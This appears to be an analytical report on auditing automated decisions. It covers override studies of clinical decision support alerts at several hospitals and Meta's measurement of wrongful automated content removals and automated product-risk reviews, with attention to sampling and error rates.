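*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they chose the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. A committee that counted all 742 as disagreements would overstate how often clinicians disagreed with the alert. It would have to check later records to learn whether the clinicians did what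 they said they would.

Counts of accepted alerts can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians who gave up an order after an alert later entered it again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Someone still has to review patients' files to judge whether an alert was right, because neither acceptance counts nor override counts measure that.

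### The Brigham studies of sampled overrides

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston have reviewed drug alerts that clinicians overrode. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, during which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They dismissed 73 per cent of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60 per cent of overrides of all types were appropriate.

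The group's earlier study of outpatients used a similar approach. The researchers took 600 of 82,889 overrides, read the patients' charts and wrote criteria for each type of alert, revising them until everyone agreed. They judged 53 per cent of the 600 appropriate, with a margin of error of about 4 points if these were a simple random sample. But the overall figure depends on the mix of alerts, and the differences between types are much larger than that margin. The differences among inpatients were as follows.

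| Alert type | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute a drug on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Substitute a drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Substitute a drug because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

The outpatient results had a similar pattern, from 92 per cent for allergies to 12 per cent for kidney recommendations. On these figures, a committee should narrow the duplicate-drug and allergy alerts, keep the kidney alerts and find out why doctors ignore them. Narrowing the allergy alerts would prevent many interruptions. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and Seger, 2016) analysed more than 150,000 allergy warnings in a single health system and found that clinicians overrode 81 per cent of inpatient warnings and 77 per cent of outpatient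 warnings.

A later study of kidney alerts, with data from 2017 and 2018, had nearly the opposite result. The software issued 42,195 alerts, and clinicians overrode every one. Two reviewers independently assessed 300 alerts that recommended a different dose and 300 that recommended avoiding the drug. They judged that only 12.5 per cent of the dose alerts should have appeared, and that clinicians had been right to override 90.5 per cent of them. For the alerts to avoid a drug, the figures were 29.6 and 76.5 per cent.

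Clinicians therefore overrode most kidney alerts in both studies, 78 per cent in the outpatient study and 100 per cent in the later one. They were usually wrong to do so in the outpatient study and usually right in the later one. Different alert logic may explain much of this difference. A committee that saw only the override rates could not have told which alerts to fix and which to keep.

A clinician's stated reason for overriding an alert helps reviewers judge the override, but it isn't decisive. One hospital let prescribers choose "inaccurate warning" as their reason. When they did, reviewers judged 40 of 48 overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, usually because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but none of the 15 overrides of interaction alerts.

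Inappropriate overrides are a minority, but they can harm patients. In another study, reviewers judged about four in five overrides in intensive care appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with an injury from a drug. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and judged 158 inappropriate. Of those, 34 put patients at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 put them at increased risk of heart damage. The researchers chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the share of inappropriate overrides may differ among their colleagues.

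### How Clickbusters chose and examined alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned this kind of review into a competition. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts in use besides the standard drug checks. They appeared 488,425 times a week and interrupted the user about 43,000 of those times. Clinicians accepted 9.1 per cent of the interrupting alerts and 1.5 per cent of all alerts shown.

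The Clickbusters programme ran for two rounds of about three months each in 2020. Eight people took part in the first round and 20 in the second, 24 different people in all. Most were clinicians and other staff whom the hospital had already trained to build content in its record system. Some had no such training, and hospital IT staff could also join alongside their normal work.

The organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and ranked each group from 1 to 10 for burden and for complexity. The burden score was the number of times an alert appeared, plus ten times the number of interruptions that clinicians overrode. For example, an alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, appeared 518 times, always as an interruption. Clinicians overrode it 388 times (75 per cent), so its score was 518 + (10 × 388) = 4,398, which placed it 58th. Participants chose their own alerts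 from the list, and staff often suggested ones that were common in the participant's speciality.

The participant then followed ten steps. She read the alert's logic, its acceptance figures and the record of earlier changes, which could show who had built it and why. She looked at a random sample of the times it had appeared, especially those when the user had not accepted it, read users' comments, and wrote to the people who received it most often. She then checked the clinical evidence and asked local experts. McCoy and colleagues advise balancing the experts' views with those of the users. For example, a breast surgeon may have firm opinions about cancer screening, but a primary care doctor usually orders it and sees the alert.

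Participants first decided whether the alert should exist. If so, they could correct its logic, change its timing, exclude some patients or users, or rewrite the text to make the expected action clear. They discussed the proposal with clinical and technical leaders, made the change in a separate copy of the system, and tested it on cases where the alert should and should not appear. Informatics staff made the changes for participants who had not trained as builders. Changes then went through the hospital's existing approval process, usually quickly and with few corrections. The last step was to monitor the alert after release and share the results.

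### The fall in alerts at Vanderbilt

| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Modified | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Switched off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer appearances a week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

McCoy and colleagues report a total reduction of 15.43 per cent, adding 10.38 per cent from the first round to 5.05 per cent from the second. Because the second percentage starts from a smaller base, it is simpler to divide the total reduction of 71,227 by the original 488,425, which gives 14.6 per cent.

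More than half of the reduction came from one unnecessary alert about chronic care management, which had appeared about 40,800 times a week. A primary care physician who was not a trained builder had reviewed it. Changes to the other 51 alerts reduced the weekly total by about 6 per cent. A hospital that copied the programme might therefore see a much smaller reduction if it had no unnecessary alert this frequent, or a larger reduction if it had several.

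The researchers also adjusted for the pandemic, which changed how many patients came and why. They measured how much the unmodified alerts had declined and reduced the programme's estimated effect by the same percentage. This method overstates the effect when a modified alert still appears sometimes. Suppose a modified alert falls from 1,000 appearances to 500 while unmodified alerts fall by 20 per cent. Without the modification, it would probably have appeared 800 times, so the programme prevented 300 appearances, but the researchers' method gives 80 per cent of 500, or 400. The two calculations agree for an alert that disappears completely. Most of the measured reduction came from such an alert, so the overstatement is probably small.

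McCoy and colleagues call each avoided appearance of an alert a click, although 91 per cent of appearances before the programme did not interrupt anyone. The ten steps include watching related measures of clinical quality, but the published results cover only the alerts and the staff, not patient outcomes. The programme's technical demands were moderate, but it took a lot of staff time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing the training and data, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20.

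### From a comment to a narrower rule

The bronchiolitis alert had a 75 per cent override rate. A Vanderbilt participant won a prize for narrowing its scope and making it easier to act on, but McCoy and colleagues do not give the override rate after these changes. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues report before-and-after figures in *Cranky comments*, their study of alerts at Partners HealthCare, the Boston network to which the Brigham belonged.

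One of the alerts was for patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It was supposed to appear if the patient's last potassium result was below 3.0 or if they had not had a test in 90 days. Users complained in the comment box that it was misfiring, with one writing, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). The researchers found that the alert also appeared when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", meaning that blood cells had burst and spoiled the sample.

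The team responsible limited the rule to patients with a numeric result below 3.0. The alert then appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

The new condition may be too narrow. Taken literally, it no longer covers patients who have not had a test in 90 days, although identifying them was one of the alert's two original purposes. It also excludes patients whose only sample was spoiled, even though they need another test. Aaron and colleagues report how much the alert volume fell for this rule, but they report no review of the cases that stopped triggering it.

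The hospital could easily do such a review by running the old and new rules on the same patients, listing the roughly 500 a week for whom only the old rule raises an alert, and having a clinician open 60 of their files at random. If none of the 60 patients needed a warning, up to about 5 per cent of the 500, or 25 patients a week, still might. If several needed one, the team could restore the 90-day condition and exclude only patients who also had a recent valid result. The team could also review a sample of the 474 remaining alerts to estimate how often the narrower rule is right.

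### Broken rules in the comment box

Nobody at Partners was reading the comments for this purpose, since hospitals collect them mainly for audit. A student happened to notice that some were angry. Aaron and colleagues then examined all 120 rules that had at least ten comments over nearly two years. For each rule, a researcher read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher checked the conclusions.

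They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but missing important information. For example, a reminder to test the blood level of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, also appeared for patients who used it only as eye drops. Another rule recommended beta blockers for patients who already took one called carvedilol, because the software listed it under a different drug class.

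A rule counted as "broken" if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 broken rules may have worked nearly all the time, and the count should not be read as an error rate. The count may also be too low, because the researchers did not investigate the 162 of the system's 282 active rules that had few or no comments.

They also tested ways to find the worst rules without reading every comment. Ranking rules by how often users left comments was worse than chance, putting eight faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 for a random ranking. Ranking them by the share of comments containing listed words or punctuation that signalled frustration put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A simple machine-learning classifier found 17 but took more work to set up. The organisation decided to send the responsible team a daily email containing every comment, with the frustrated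 ones highlighted.

Reviewing override explanations depends on users writing something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that in two Saudi hospitals, fewer than one override in 200 had a free-text explanation, and about two-thirds of those explanations were meaningless.

### The expert panel at Mayo Clinic

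A large hospital system can't give every alert as much attention as the digoxin rule received. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues looked for a quicker method at Mayo Clinic in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025). They found that 11 of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in its hospitals accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. They excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which the Brigham researchers had studied most closely.

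The team took the alerts that fired most often to an existing panel of more than 30 people, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. For each alert, the coordinator asked why the hospital needed it, why users overrode it and whether it required more work. The panel reviewed the most-overridden alerts in one session. It found that an alert about suicidal thoughts, which nurses overrode 98 per cent of the time, was triggered by old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for admission.

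The panel worked quickly because it looked at names, numbers and trends without judging a sample of patients' files. As a result, its members could agree that an alert had a problem but couldn't explain it precisely. They attributed four of the eight alerts with consistently high override numbers to regulation or compliance. A committee can improve such alerts but may not be free to remove them.

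One alert that the panel did not recognise needed closer investigation. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the recorded infection, and overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews suggested that overrides rose because universal masking ended around that time and because nurses at one site considered the alert somebody else's job. The alert had originally given infection-control administrators a list of patients to check, and was later extended to nurses and doctors. The team recommended returning it to the administrators as a silent alert.

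Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how the redesigned alert performed, and they leave the long-term effects on fatigue and patients to future research. They also found that no clinician was clearly responsible for an alert once it was in use. They recommend giving each alert a continuing clinical owner. Such an owner would presumably have noticed the isolation problem sooner.

The Mayo panel and the Vanderbilt participants reviewed rules, which a builder can often fix by editing one condition. If a machine-learned model raises the alert, the committee can change the threshold or show the alert to different staff, but correcting the prediction itself usually means retraining the model and then checking patients whose results have changed.

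### Software that proposes changes to alerts

Researchers have used machine learning to find conditions that human reviewers might miss. In a Vanderbilt project, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, software analysed how users had responded to alerts and suggested readable changes to the criteria. The suggestions that experts approved could have eliminated 9.3 per cent of alert appearances. The data came from 2019, and human reviewers had since found some of the same improvements through Clickbusters and the hospital's monthly meetings about alerts with low acceptance rates. That overlap suggests some of the software's suggestions were sensible, but it also means a hospital with a strong manual review would gain less from them.

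Like a model trained on reviewers' verdicts, software that learns from clinicians' responses can pick up their mistakes. Such software might have recommended hiding the kidney alerts in the older Brigham data, even though reviewers found that clinicians had been wrong to override nearly all of them. The allergy study *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, warns that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. The study instead used records of drugs a patient had already received to infer which ones the patient tolerates. Those records are much better evidence that an allergy warning is unnecessary than a busy doctor's dismissal of it.

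Language models can also propose changes from a description of the alert. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) tested this on seven alerts that people had already reviewed in Clickbusters, so the researchers had human suggestions for them too. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026), Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues asked several models to write a set of triage rules, which sort patients by urgency. They wanted to reduce the cost of developing such rules, which clinicians and developers normally have to revise together several times.

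A rule proposed by a language model still needs the same tests as one written by a person. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, notes that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant drug interactions in simulated cases, and recommends that a pharmacist or physician check the output. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may miss fewer. But a missed interaction produces no alert, so users have nothing to override or complain about, and a committee that relies on their reactions would not discover it.

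### When fewer alerts becomes the goal

The quickest way to reduce alerts is to switch off the ones that appear most often, whether or not they are useful. Clickbusters gave a prize for the largest reduction in clicks, and its main scoring system also favoured making changes. Participants could earn up to 4 points for analysing an alert, 2 for designing a change, 4 for building it and 5 for evaluating it. These points were multiplied by the sum of the alert's burden and complexity ranks. For an alert ranked 10 and 8, analysis alone could earn 72 points and the full process 270. A participant who correctly concluded that an alert should stay as it was would tend to score less than one who changed it.

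The programme had several protections against this. Evaluation earned more points than any other stage, participants had to review the clinical evidence, and other people approved the changes. Participants left 32 of the 84 alerts unchanged, so the scoring evidently did not push them to alter every alert. Awarding the same points for a well-supported decision to keep an alert as for a decision to change it would be a stronger protection.

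Preferring the alert that appears less often can also rank two versions in the wrong order. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a randomised trial that compared a redesigned alert recommending beta blockers with a commercial one. The redesigned alert appeared 106 times and the commercial one 59 times. Clinicians prescribed the drug after 15 of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones. Prescribing is not a patient outcome, but it is much closer to one than the number of alerts is.

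The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the alert is meant to prevent. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a Brigham clinician told interviewers, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable." But another complained about the hospital's flag for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, saying, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." A committee could set a different minimum acceptance rate for each level of harm, though the clinicians who receive the alerts and the people responsible for safety might disagree on the levels.

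*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts that wrongly fail to appear are particularly difficult to detect. These failures can happen when a laboratory changes a code, a software upgrade alters a field, or someone disables a rule by accident. A programme that measures only the reduction in alerts would count such a fault as progress. Partners therefore also monitored changes in how often each rule fired, in its logic and in the codes it used. This would catch a rule that suddenly stopped firing, but not one that has missed the same patients since its launch. To find those patients, reviewers have to sample people who received no alert, much as U.S. Bank's investigators did with transactions.

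*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring*, a 2026 proposal, describes a system that would cap the number of alerts in each hospital unit and suppress predictions that fail its checks. A planned audit log would let staff review the suppressed alerts later. The cap resembles those at U.S. Bank, so the hospital would need to decide before launch who reads the log, how often, and who can raise the cap if patients are coming to harm.

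## Meta's automatic content removals and product-risk decisions

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of posts a day at the end of 2024. Someone whose post is removed by Meta's software can only complain afterwards, whereas a doctor can dismiss a bad alert before it affects a patient. Meta also lets software make many decisions about the risks of its new products. It now publishes estimates of how many removals are wrong. It says it audits the product decisions too, but it has not published any results.

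### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, detected nudity and removed the post without human involvement. Meta, then called Facebook, bans most photographs of uncovered female nipples but allows them for breast cancer awareness.

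The user appealed to the company and then to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to rule independently on disputed moderation decisions. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding. After the Board chose the case, Meta restored the post in December, too late for the October campaign, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, noting in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that Meta had learned of the mistake only through the Board's process.

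The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Meta denied that this was the cause in its reply of February 2021. People who post banned nudity sometimes mention breast cancer to fool the software, so Meta could not exempt every post with those words. The classifier learns from examples that reviewers have labelled, and it had few from which to learn the exception because breast cancer posts were very rare compared with nudity that broke the rules. If Meta was right, better text recognition would help only if the model also learned what the text implied about the picture.

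The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of text in images. It also recommended a sampled review, in which Meta would continuously analyse a "statistically representative sample" of automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them. Finally, it wanted Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed. That share depends on who appeals, so it is not an error rate.

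### Meta's answer and the Board's rating

Meta committed to act on three items and to study three others, but the sampling audit was not among them. For text detection, Meta promised to sample more training data and to use more human review when the software's confidence was low. More training data may improve a classifier, but collecting it doesn't measure how often the classifier is wrong. Meta also claimed that it typically launched automated removals only when they were at least as accurate as its reviewers, but it didn't give either accuracy rate.

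By January 2024, Meta had said it already did the audit. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) reported that the company had published nothing to demonstrate this. The Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concluded that Meta had not addressed the recommendation, because it had bundled the audit with text detection and never engaged with the procedure the Board had outlined.

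Meta counts its overall response more favourably. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that it had committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 per cent of 326 recommendations. Exploring a recommendation may not lead to its adoption. For example, Meta explored whether to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, then declined to do so.

Meta changed its text detection in July 2021, and the Oversight Board considers that recommendation implemented. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), between 25 February and 27 March 2023 the change helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The Board reports another 1,000 such posts from 21 March to 18 April, after Meta had also added a classifier for health content. The Board's *Educational posts about ovulation*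 (2024) attributes 3,500 posts over 30 days to the two changes. That figure appears to be the sum of the other two, although they cover different periods.

All these figures count posts sent to a reviewer, and Meta hasn't reported how many the reviewers left up. Without that number, we can't tell how many of the 2,500 posts were legitimate ones that the change kept from being wrongly removed. If reviewers removed most of them, then most were using the words as a disguise, and the old classifier had classified those correctly. The figures also leave out posts that the improved software still removed by mistake.

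Meta still made some of these mistakes after the repair. In October and November 2024, 15 users in 11 countries posted breast cancer content that Meta removed, including drawings of symptoms and photographs of mastectomy scars. Meta restored all 15 users' content after the Oversight Board asked about it. In an earlier case, Meta had removed an animated guide to breast self-examination nine years after a user posted it, when fewer than 500 people had viewed it. The Board chose these cases because Meta had made a mistake, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

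### Why prevalence misses wrongful removals

Meta was already sampling content to estimate prevalence, the share of all content views in which people saw something that broke the rules. It samples views, labels the content that people saw, and publishes the estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, or seven or eight views in every 10,000.

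Prevalence is a good measure of exposure because violating posts count for more when more people see them. But a post gets no further views once Meta removes it. If the classifier removed every breast cancer post on Instagram as soon as it appeared, none of those removals would enter the prevalence sample, and prevalence would not rise. To find wrongful removals, Meta has to sample the removed posts.

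Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a sample. People label removed items in several languages as violating or not, and precision is the share that truly violated the rules. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks any tie. Meta says it expresses the uncertainty as a 95 per cent range. In its example, precision is 98 to 99 per cent. Meta writes that 9,800 to 9,900 of 10,000 items were "incorrectly" identified as violating, but it must mean "correctly".

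Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company uses precision to calculate the number of wrongful removals. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies each type's error rate by its number of removals, and adds up the results. The types of harm are strata, like the routine and high-value loans in the lender's sample.

The strata matter because most removals are of spam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta removes 200 million pieces of spam, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and 5 million posts for violence and incitement, 30 per cent of them wrongly. Its overall precision would be about 94 per cent, with 11.5 million mistakes in 205 million removals, and that figure would hide the much higher error rate for violence and incitement. Meta's integrity reports give only overall precision, as one percentage for Facebook and another for Instagram.

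When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but it can hide the kind of mistake the Board found. Breast cancer posts are a tiny part of nudity removals, so Meta would assign them the error rate of the broader group.

Meta first published a precision measure in December 2025, nearly five years after the Board had asked for a representative sample. The measure comes close to that request, but it combines removals by software with removals by people and covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. Meta doesn't give the sample size or explain whether it restores sampled posts that its reviewers find were wrongly removed, although the Board wanted the audit to reverse mistakes as well as count them.

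### From one or two in ten to one in eleven

In January 2025, Meta announced that it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong, and repeated the estimate in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It loosened its hate speech rules and changed how it enforced others. Software would continue to look for illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on user reports before acting.

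The results since then, from Meta's own reports, are as follows.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Violating content that people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved | Largely unchanged in most areas |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began | Violent content up on Facebook |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Nudity and violent content up on both, bullying up on Facebook |
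| Q4 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled them | Violent content down on Facebook, nudity up on Instagram |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Nudity down on Facebook, violent content up on both |

On the favourable reading, Meta now makes far fewer mistakes. Its US mistakes fell sharply within months, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's improvement, from just over 87 per cent, is probably too large to be chance. Even with simple random samples of only 1,000 removals in each period, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points. Facebook's change of roughly one point is harder to judge, because Meta would need about 6,600 labelled removals in each period for the margin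 to be that small. It may well have that many, but it publishes the percentages without a sample size or a range.

The bug is evidence that Meta measures mistakes often enough to notice a short-lived fault. Meta doesn't report how many posts the bug affected or whether the company restored them.

Even at these rates, many people lose posts they were entitled to publish. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, quotes Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reports that wrongful removals were less than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced and about one in ten of all removals. The one-in-ten figure is the useful one for judging the removal system, because nearly all of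 the hundreds of billions of items people produced were never candidates for removal.

The number of mistakes also fell much more than the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose Meta removed a million posts a week in a country and 15 per cent of the removals, or 150,000, were mistakes. Cutting mistakes by 75 per cent leaves 37,500. If those are 10 per cent of removals, Meta is now removing 375,000 posts a week. In this example, most of the improvement comes from removing less. Meta's 75 per cent figure is for the United States and its precision figure is global, so we can't tell how much of the actual fall came from removing less.

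Removing fewer posts is a legitimate way to make fewer mistakes if the posts that stay up do little harm. But a count of mistakes can't show whether a drop came from removing less or from telling good posts and bad ones apart more accurately.

The looser rules also complicate the comparison because the December 2024 estimate and the 2026 precision figures use different standards. If Meta now permits an insult that it used to ban, removing it counts as a mistake only under the new rules. Meta could compare the figures properly by having today's reviewers label removals from before January 2025 under today's rules.

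### More harm left up

In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to changes it made to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest evidence that fewer removals left more harmful content visible. Meta then took further measures, including better enforcement guidance.

Violent content fell from 0.19–0.20 per cent of Facebook views to 0.15–0.16 per cent by the last quarter of 2025, which Meta credited to adjustments in its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21 per cent, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Meta describes this as an increase of 0.05 per cent, meaning percentage points, but the share of views rose by about a third. On Instagram, the share rose by more than half, from 0.09–0.10 per cent to 0.14–0.15 per cent. Meta's explanation is plausible because wars and attacks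 produce violent footage, but Meta doesn't separate the effect of the events from that of its own enforcement.

Meta has attributed other increases to changes in measurement. When nudity appeared to rise on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, Meta said that views of it had not really increased. It said new reviewer training and workflows were the main reason for the rises in the third quarter and the reason for another on Instagram in the fourth. Better-trained reviewers might well recognise violations that others had missed. But if the reviewers' standard changed, the series can't show whether harm rose or fell. The newly trained reviewers could settle this by relabelling some of the previous quarter's sample.

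In March 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97 per cent of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement. Meta's prevalence figures don't show a collapse on that scale. In June 2026, however, the group found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026).

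That finding and Meta's mostly steady prevalence can both be true. The finding counts comments while prevalence counts views, so a large rise in comments that few people read would barely affect prevalence. Meta also labels its sample by its own rules, so comments that it began to allow in January 2025 no longer count as violations, even if critics consider them hateful. People who think the old rule was right would therefore say that Meta's measure now leaves out some of the harm.

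### Language models that remove posts and label samples

Meta is replacing some of its older classifiers and human review with large language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently outperforms existing methods. In early tests on sexual solicitation, the software caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. That would be a real improvement in accuracy if it held in normal use, but Meta does not give the number of cases in the tests.

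In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. In the next enforcement report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the change in measurement might account for part of it. If the model that looks for violations and the model that labels the sample both miss the same kind of image, the image stays up and is counted as harmless. Having people label a random part of the sample, as described in the section on sampling, would reveal these shared misses.

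The published measures also give little information about closed accounts. Precision, as Meta defines it, covers pieces of content, but a mistakenly closed account can mean losing years of photographs or a business. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often more AI. Meta had said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if software rejects some appeals before they reach those people. Meta reported in March that the Oversight Board would review its approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

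### Automatic decisions about product risks

Before Meta launches a feature, it assesses whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. People used to do nearly all of these reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), based on internal documents, reported a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of them. The plan covered important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people share content.

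The product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets conditions to meet before launch. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write rules in advance for the parts of a decision that need no discussion, such as data deletion, and software applies them. Anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

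As Sherman describes it, this is mostly a system of rules, and there is a good argument for it. A reviewer may forget to ask whether a new feature deletes location data on time, whereas a rule can be applied to every launch. Reviewers would then have more time for questions that need judgement. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta also says it automates only low-risk decisions and keeps a separate process for products in the European Union.

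In NPR's report, as carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025), Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, worries about product teams filling in the questionnaire because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He says some earlier self-assessments became "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepts that automation could streamline the process but expects the quality of review to suffer if Meta automates too much. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* quotes a more sympathetic view from the same reporting, that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, provided that people check it.

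Meta replied, according to WYSU, that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human assesses. In the WYSU report and Sherman's interview, the company does not disclose how many decisions it audits, how it chooses them, who judges them or how often they are wrong. It is also unclear what the auditors examine, which probably matters most. If they only check whether the software applied the right rule to the questionnaire answers, they will approve a decision based on a false or careless answer. To test Krieger's concern, they would have to look at the product, talk to its engineers and repeat the assessment without seeing the first result.

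Auditors would also need to check whether projects classified as low risk really are. Meta says that people handle the difficult cases, but this depends on the software identifying those cases correctly. If it classifies a risky project as low risk, no person sees the project unless it happens to be in the audit.

Serious mistakes are likely to be rare here, so the audit has to be large or well stratified. Suppose the software approves 2,000 projects a year and overlooks a serious risk in 20 of them (again, the numbers are invented). A random audit of 100 projects would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. Auditing a larger share of the projects that involve children or sensitive data would improve those odds. Those audits should also come before launch, because a faulty privacy setting can expose people's data before an auditor reviews the project.

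An outsider has some access to the privacy part of this process. TechRepublic reports that since 2012 an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to carry out privacy reviews of product updates. Under a tougher 2019 order, an independent assessor examines the privacy programme every two years and must do its own sampling and testing rather than rely mainly on what management says. The assessor could in principle draw automated decisions at random and compare them with the products. But because its task is to assess the privacy programme, a decision that wrongly dismissed a misinformation risk could fall outside its work. The order also doesn't require Meta to publish an error rate for automated decisions.

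### A panel that picks cases and a team that samples

The Oversight Board and Meta's measurement team review some of the same removals but can find different problems. Suppose one nudity removal in 1,000 is a breast cancer post. A random sample of 10,000 nudity removals would contain about ten such posts. Even if all ten were removed by mistake, they would lower precision by only 0.1 percentage points, which the measurement team could easily overlook. The Board found the problem from a single appeal because the user explained what the post was for.

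The Board can also question the rule. Instagram's short guidelines told users not to post nudity, but Facebook's standards, which also applied to Instagram, made an exception for breast cancer. A reviewer who labelled the Brazilian post by the Instagram guidelines might have marked the removal as correct. The Board identified the contradiction, and Meta added the exception to the guidelines. The Board also published its reasons, which may affect how fair people think the system is. Researchers have tested this question in experiments on moderation panels.

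However, the Board hears only from people who persist with an appeal, so it can't tell whether the 15 posts from 2024 were nearly all of that autumn's mistakes or a few among thousands. Meta's team can include posts whose owners never complained and detect a sudden change such as the bug. But the team applies Meta's rules as they stand, and Meta decides which of the team's results to publish.

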